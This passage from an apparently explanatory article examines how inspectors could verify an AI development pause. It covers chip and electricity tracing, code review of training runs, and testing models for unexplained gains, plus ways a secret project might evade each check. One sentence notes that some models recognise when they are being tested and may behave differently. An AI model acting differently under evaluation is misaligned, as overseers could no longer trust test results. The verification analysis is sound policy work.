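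Electricity records have the same problem. A site with 100 H100s uses about 100 kilowatts, as do many ordinary businesses. Those chips would take almost eight years to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but in one year they could run more than 10,000 experiments with one-billion-parameter models, which is a lot of preparatory research.

Sales records can narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, but about a million chips might remain unaccounted for. They also think nobody could completely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. Their estimates come from public information, so intelligence agencies may do better.

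For now, people are easier to trace than small clusters. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, few enough that governments could identify many of them. A secret project would have to recruit some of these researchers, and any recruit might report it. This advantage shrinks if the project needs only a few people, and disappears once AI systems can do the work.

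### Checking later training runs

A secret group that finds a better method still needs a lot of computation to train a large model with it. With 1,000 H100s, the group could do about 8,600 test runs of one-billion-parameter models in a month, but the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run from the earlier examples would take almost three years. It would therefore be tempted to do the final training on a larger cluster that inspectors already monitor.

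Scher proposes that anyone training on a monitored cluster, or at least anyone training above a certain size, submit all their code. Inspectors, probably with automated help, would check that every method was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. If they found an unfamiliar optimizer, they could stop the run and ask where it came from, even if they had never detected the experiments that produced it. They would have far fewer runs to examine than if they tried to judge every small experiment, and the code would be direct evidence of what the developer was about to use.

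The check only works against methods that leave a recognisable trace. A new optimizer does, but a better learning rate is only a different number in a configuration file, and inspectors couldn't tell whether it came from 200 secret runs or a lucky guess. Better training data is also hard to recognise. Researchers have proposed ways to verify which data a developer used, but Scher says these verification methods need more work, and an agreement would still have to define what counts as a forbidden improvement.

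If the pause permits small-scale research, a new method in a later training run may have come from lawful work, so finding one doesn't establish a violation. Inspectors could treat a new method as evidence of a violation only if the agreement had banned the research or restricted which methods developers may use.

Testing finished models might reveal some improvements that a review of the code misses. If an agreement holds computation and research steady, models shouldn't become much more capable, so an unexplained improvement would suggest that somebody had found a better method, better data or more computation. Independent testers could compare each new model's performance with what they would expect from its declared computation and known methods, then ask for an explanation if it did much better.

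Unexplained performance in a model is only a reason to investigate. Researchers still can't reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources used to build it, and some models can recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. If the pause permits research, testers would also have to allow for lawful progress. If methods improved by a factor of 1.7 a year, for example, testers would need to decide how far above that rate a model must be before its performance counted as unexplained. Testing would also miss discoveries that a company saves until the pause ends, because there would be no improved model to test.

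Neither check helps if the secret group trains the final model on its own chips. Training would take almost three years with today's methods, but the ninefold improvement from the earlier two-year example would cut this to less than four months.
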